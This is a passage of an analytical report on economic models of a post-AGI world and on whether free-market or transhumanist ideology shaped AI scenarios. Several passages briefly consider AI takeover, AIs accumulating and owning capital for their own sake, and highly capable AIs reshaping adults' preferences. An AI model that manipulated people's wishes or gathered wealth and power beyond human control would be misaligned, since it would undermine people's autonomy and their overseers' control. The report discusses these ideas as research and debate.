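Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches the same end point but divides work differently. He separates "bottleneck" tasks, which are essential for growth, from "supplementary" ones, which are not. In his model, all bottleneck tasks are automated as computing power expands, though people may keep some supplementary work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of output approaches zero.

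Workers' share of output can shrink toward zero without their pay falling. Suppose all human work is worth one unit of computing, and the economy has one unit of computers. Workers then get half of output. If the computers grow to 99 units and each unit still produces as much as before, workers get 1% of output but earn the same amount as at the start.

Some economists also expect jobs to survive. Daniel Susskind's *What Will Remain for People to Do?* points out that even if machines are better than people at every task, they will not necessarily perform all of them once the whole economy has adjusted. This is again an argument from comparative advantage, which guarantees people some work but not any particular wage.

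These models explicitly assume competitive markets. If a few firms owned most of the machines and agreed not to bid against each other for workers, pay could be lower than the models predict. The models generally leave out whether property rights survive, because wages can be calculated without knowing who owns the machines. But once wages are 3% of output, people's living standards depend far more on who owns the other 97% than on wages.

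| Model | Property titles survive | Shares bring control | Competition sets wages and growth | What changes without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Patel | Assumed, with humans as the owners | Partly argued, since they treat ownership as a source of power | Argued at length | If AIs can own capital, the richest people may lose ground too |
| Drago and Laine | Silent for those already in power | Silent on whether they can control their AIs | Argued from employers' incentives | If they lose control of the AIs, they end up as weak as everyone else |
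| *AI 2027* | Depends on the ending | Rejected | Hardly used | The robot economy grows much the same without markets |
| Korinek and Suh | Silent | Silent | Assumed openly | Employers with market power can pay less |

### What do economists take for granted?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks economists' training makes some of these gaps hard to see. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), he argues that two well-supported principles conflict when applied to an AI that can do anything an ambitious adult can do, because it is both a worker and a product. The first principle is that labour keeps its value as a population grows, because people find new things to do. The second is that a product's price falls as demand for it grows, because manufacturers learn to make it cheaply.

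One principle therefore implies that the chips, electricity and robots for an AI worker will stay expensive, and the other implies that they will become cheap. Byrnes answers that their price depends on whether AIs find profitable new work faster than factories can build more AIs. Either way, both the work and the number of AIs keep growing, and he concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. That contradicts a third principle, that economies never grow so fast.

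Byrnes also notes in passing that he assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, and calls these assumptions "highly dubious". A reader suggested that rich owners would still pay people to be entertainers and companions. Byrnes agreed, but replied that if people owned capital, feared no expropriation and could still pass effective laws, the outcome would already be far better than he expected. On this view, the economic model applies only if the hardest problems have already been solved.

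Seven months later, Byrnes made a broader criticism in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), arguing that the words "labor" and "capital" carry hidden assumptions. "Capital" implies a tool that people use, while "labor" implies something that learns, starts companies and pursues its own aims. An economist who classifies AI as capital may never ask whether it could do those things.

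A commenter on *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, the same post under a slightly different title, gave the fullest defence. The commenter argued that economists ignore AIs that launch coups or start businesses because they do not expect AI to have those abilities, not because they mistake it for a simple tool. The commenter quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote that AI does not fit neatly into the categories of more labour, more capital or higher productivity. Shortages of chips and electricity could also slow the growth Byrnes predicts.

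Byrnes objected to economists who cannot imagine such an AI at all and who take the strangeness of its consequences as proof that it is impossible. He did not object to those who only doubt that it will arrive. The commenter agreed that some economists have this blind spot but doubted that economics causes it, since many non-economists have it too. Byrnes conceded that he might be wrong about why those economists think this way. His evidence was mostly conversations and published remarks, which can show that some economists make the error but not that their training caused it.

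Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) that the mathematics in economic models is usually right, and that the problems come from what economists leave out before they start. Many economists assume that property rights are well defined and enforced. In practice, he writes, a property right is often a row in a database, and it holds only as long as a state is able and willing to enforce it.

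Kulveit doubts that human preferences would stay fixed. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, often just by explaining consequences or offering something new. Much more capable AIs might be able to change what adults want in the same way, which would undermine the usual reason for letting everyone trade freely. He suggests that the law might have to protect adults' minds as it now protects children's. This challenges free-market economics more deeply than a worry about theft does, because a person whose wishes somebody else has shaped can sign away her shares willingly.

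He also calculates that if an analysis depends on ten separate assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent. If the same thing made them all true, such as a government that stayed in control of AI, the chance could be as high as 60%. The calculation is a fair warning about relying on many assumptions, but a poor estimate of how often economists will be wrong.

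Kulveit names Trammell and Patel's essay as one of his targets. This is somewhat unfair, because the essay does discuss robotic armies, the collapse of democracy and countries that outgrow everyone who might punish them. But it doesn't discuss AIs that own things. It describes future entrepreneurs as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", and the only heirs it considers are human.

Economists have also begun to examine what Kulveit says they take for granted. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, though Carvalho calls this a tail risk. An economist who commented on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* largely agreed with Kulveit and blamed academic journals, saying their reviewers dislike unfamiliar models. If so, the published literature gives a misleading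 picture of what economists think.

In June 2026, Trammell and Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, discussed with Patel what would happen if some people or AIs valued accumulating wealth for its own sake. An AI that did so and could own property would spend almost nothing on itself and reinvest the rest. By Trammell and Patel's reasoning, the most patient savers eventually own nearly everything.

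## Did ideology produce these scenarios?

An AI that piles up wealth for its own sake resembles a caricature of a capitalist. Some critics think such resemblances show where the scenarios came from. Their strongest claim is that people steeped in free-market thinking tried to imagine superhuman machines and described their own economic system, or themselves.

### A complaint from inside

Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist and AI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *The Extropian Creed* (2000). He had spent a month on the Extropians' mailing list and described their outlook as "libertarian transhumanism". His best evidence is his friend Sasha Chislenko, who designed software that recommends products. Chislenko coined "hypereconomics" for an economy in which AI agents make small payments for everything. A shopping agent would buy lettuce, trade options on lettuce, and pay other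 agents for advice about where to get advice. Chislenko had left the Soviet Union convinced that government was almost entirely evil. His politics and his forecast are clearly connected, but his case alone doesn't show that ideology produced the other scenarios.

The rest of the evidence is weaker. Goertzel quotes Hans Moravec telling an interviewer in 1993 that the social and economic effects of robots were "largely irrelevant", because robots would leave people behind anyway. Goertzel treats this as extreme anti-socialism, but that same year Moravec published his plan for voters to tax robot companies and live on the proceeds. Goertzel also wrote that Extropian doctrine excluded socialists, although More had said in 1998 that he ruled out only systems that suppress experiment and dissent.

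Political labels are a poor guide to whether ideology produced these scenarios. In 2000 Goertzel wanted people to oppose the alliance of transhumanism and libertarianism "with great vigor". Yet *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls him "a vocal cyberlibertarian" and contrasts him with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who favour centralised approaches to safety.

### Chiang's mirror

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this was how a technology company behaves when it grows as fast as it can and destroys its competitors. He argued that corporations, unlike most adults, cannot step back and ask whether a goal is still worth pursuing. He thought their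 owners had therefore "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" by imagining machines that cannot do so either.

Scott Alexander replied to this argument from resemblance in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), saying that anyone can find resemblances anywhere. By the same method, he joked, one could say that nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because their own project had snowballed from a small discovery into a bomb. He accepted that companies and superintelligences might both pursue a goal while ignoring what people value, but thought this gave no reason to doubt that superintelligences could be dangerous.

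Alexander also objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the fear before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. This is a strong reply to Chiang's account of where the fear came from, though the two had belonged to the Extropians' mostly Californian circle. Some readers thought Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was mainly warning about capitalism. One added that the companies most likely to build a runaway AI care about money above almost everything else. On that reading, the resemblance between capitalism and runaway AI is a reason to worry about both.

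### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres rely on documented connections instead. Their acronym "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as one bundle of overlapping ideologies. They argued in a 2024 paper that the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of this bundle. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises the paper's thesis on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as the claim that the motive for building such an AI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

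That claim is about eugenics and has little to do with markets. The evidence is largely that people and institutions overlap. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gives the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Such links are much better evidence that ideas spread between the groups than a resemblance is. They show that ideas could easily pass from one group to another, but not which ideas a particular argument depends on.

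Torres also divides the bundle into accelerationists, who want AI quickly, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who think it will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky, one of the bundle's best-known members, wants governments to ban superintelligence, which would be odd if free-market ideology held the bundle together.

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, grants that the two camps share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks Torres assumes that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all, and that the real dispute is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. This is a good reply to people who dismiss the danger because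 of who believes in it, but it is less convincing as an account of how people form such expectations, since their philosophy may influence which facts they look for.

### What the historians found

In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), the political theorists Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier studied the Extropians' published writings and the archive of their mailing list. (Duncan Bell is not Tom Bell, who co-founded *Extropy*.) They confirm much of Goertzel's account and find that most Extropians of the early 1990s hoped to replace the state's police, defence and money with private contracts, perhaps starting at sea or in space.

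But Bell and Taillandier begin their history in the 1920s with two British socialists, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Both wanted scientists to take control of human evolution, and expected their descendants to colonise the solar system. Bernal imagined people gradually merging with machines. Both men thought getting rid of capitalism was a necessary step.

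Bell and Taillandier also distinguish Bostrom from the Extropians. He doubted that the "invisible hand" would preserve leisure and play, and wanted states to subsidise beneficial enhancements, outlaw harmful ones and cooperate against threats to human survival. They criticise him instead for leaving the existing order of states and corporations largely in place.

This is the best evidence on the question, and it supports the strong claim only for one group in one period. Even for that group, the account may be slightly too simple. Bell and Taillandier write of More's "unconditional rejection of the state", but in 1991 More left open whether protecting property requires a state.

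In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, Alexander Thomas (2024) argues that transhumanists treat life as an engineering problem and nature as material to use, and that this attitude reflects capitalism. His argument does not depend on anyone having read Hayek. But Thomas's own history makes the connection doubtful. He finds much the same attitude in Francis Bacon, who wrote in the 1620s, and describes Haldane and Bernal as forerunners too. Capitalism may encourage this attitude, but people held it before there were factories, and some who held it opposed capitalism.

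Ideology may better explain why the scenarios spread than where they came from. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, Thomas suggests that longtermism appeals to Silicon Valley because it gives the people who build technology the central role in history. Rich people who like a theory can bring it money and attention decades after someone else thought of it.

### The same ideas without the markets

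I. J. Good used no economics in his 1965 argument that machines would design ever better machines. He concluded that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument could fail if each improvement were much harder than the last, whether the work was done in a Soviet research institute or a Californian company.

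The fear that machines will replace workers is far older. David Ricardo first thought that machinery benefited everyone, then changed his mind in the 1821 edition of his *Principles*. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on employing workers. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine. His profit stays the same, but the following year he has only £5,500 left to employ people, so many lose their jobs. Ricardo also believed that population growth tends to push wages towards subsistence. Much of Hanson's wage argument therefore predates computers.

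Ricardo was a free trader, so his example alone doesn't show that the idea is independent of free-market politics. But Marx praised him for changing his mind. John Maynard Keynes, who wanted governments to manage the economy, wrote in 1930 of "technological unemployment", which he expected to be a temporary problem on the way to a fifteen-hour working week. In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, who had campaigned for national economic planning in the United States, compared workers to the farm horses that tractors replaced.

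Some critics of capitalism also find such scenarios plausible. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) expects AI to act as both labour and capital, and draws on the philosopher John Rawls to argue for sharing the wealth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the ideology of unconstrained technological development but accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible. These works show that people can believe the scenarios without liking free markets. They are weaker evidence of independent origin than Good or Leontief, because they appeared after the transhumanists had made the ideas familiar.

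### The three tests applied

The table applies the tests from the start of the report: whether there is a record of borrowing, whether the conclusion needs a free-market assumption, and whether the author passed over alternatives.

| Scenario | Record of borrowing | Need for a free-market assumption | Alternatives | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion or local takeoff | None found | None | Hanson argued for a shared takeoff | Absent |
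| Very low wages for uploads | Thin | Nobody limits copying | Discussed briefly | Partial |
| Programs that trade with one another | Clear | Knowledge is dispersed | Central control, which the authors rejected with reasons | Strong |
| Private law for programs or people | Clear | Competing agencies keep the peace | State law, which some authors rejected | Strong |
| AIs that respect human property | Thin | Titles stay secure | Taxes and pensions | Partial |

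Economics influenced the debate about takeoff mostly through Hanson's objections. He relied on the division of labour, which he also used to argue against private law. His conclusion requires only that ideas spread. Yudkowsky's comparison with compound interest is ordinary arithmetic.

Ideology's role in the wage argument is mixed because the argument adds one laissez-faire premise, unlimited copying, to textbook economics. Hanson defended that premise first as a starting point and later as a forecast. Someone could accept either defence and still dislike the result.

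Trade between programs is the clearest case of free-market influence, because Miller and Drexler's design depends on Hayek's account of knowledge. The claim that AIs would gain from trading with people comes more from Ricardo than from any free-market school.

Anarcho-capitalism influenced the ideas about law in Miller and Drexler's papers and in Vinge's fiction. Hanson's hope that robots would respect human savings is harder to trace to anarcho-capitalism, because he relied on self-interest, as David Friedman did, but wanted one set of legal institutions for everybody. Free-market distrust of government may even have helped to produce Yudkowsky's Sysop, which is the opposite of a market.

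### What the origin of an idea can tell us

Whether ideology produced these scenarios doesn't settle whether they are true. Alexander points out that Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, but misconduct in Hollywood has no effect on the climate. Hanson's growth formula likewise gives the same answer whoever derives it. Economists found that AI sellers can keep prices high by running the markets, a result that would hold regardless of what Miller and Drexler had read.

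An idea's origin does affect how much weight to give to agreement about it. Suppose a person is twice as likely to accept a scenario if it is true as if it is false. If five people reach it independently, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If four of them took it from the fifth without checking it, the odds only double. The idea that machines could replace most workers has several independent sources. The prediction of subsistence wages for uploads comes largely from Hanson, so Bostrom and Caplan's later agreement adds evidence only to the extent that they checked the prediction themselves.

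The ideological origins of these scenarios can also suggest which alternatives they neglected. In a 1967 essay, the socialist economist Oskar Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second, and that the market was a computing device from before the electronic age. Hayek would have answered that nobody could supply the computer with the facts. A superintelligence that could gather many of those facts would reopen the argument, yet the early scenarios seldom showed one planning production for the public. Bell and Taillandier offer a broader reason for such gaps. They find that transhumanists of all political views have put more hope in changing human nature than in designing better institutions.

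Gaps in present research are easier to measure. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by subject. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro connect this gap to the history that Gebru and Torres describe, but the counts cannot show that the history caused it. The method probably widens the gap, because each paper received only one label and the definition of "ethics" included discrimination.

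Free-market advocates were only partly responsible for which ideas went unexplored. When Goertzel suggested on the Extropians' mailing list that compassion might be a universal value, he got some hostile replies and the discussion returned to earlier topics. He then left rather than pay the subscription. A cover story on AI and capitalism in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* takes the danger of superintelligence seriously and criticizes most of the left for still not engaging with AI.
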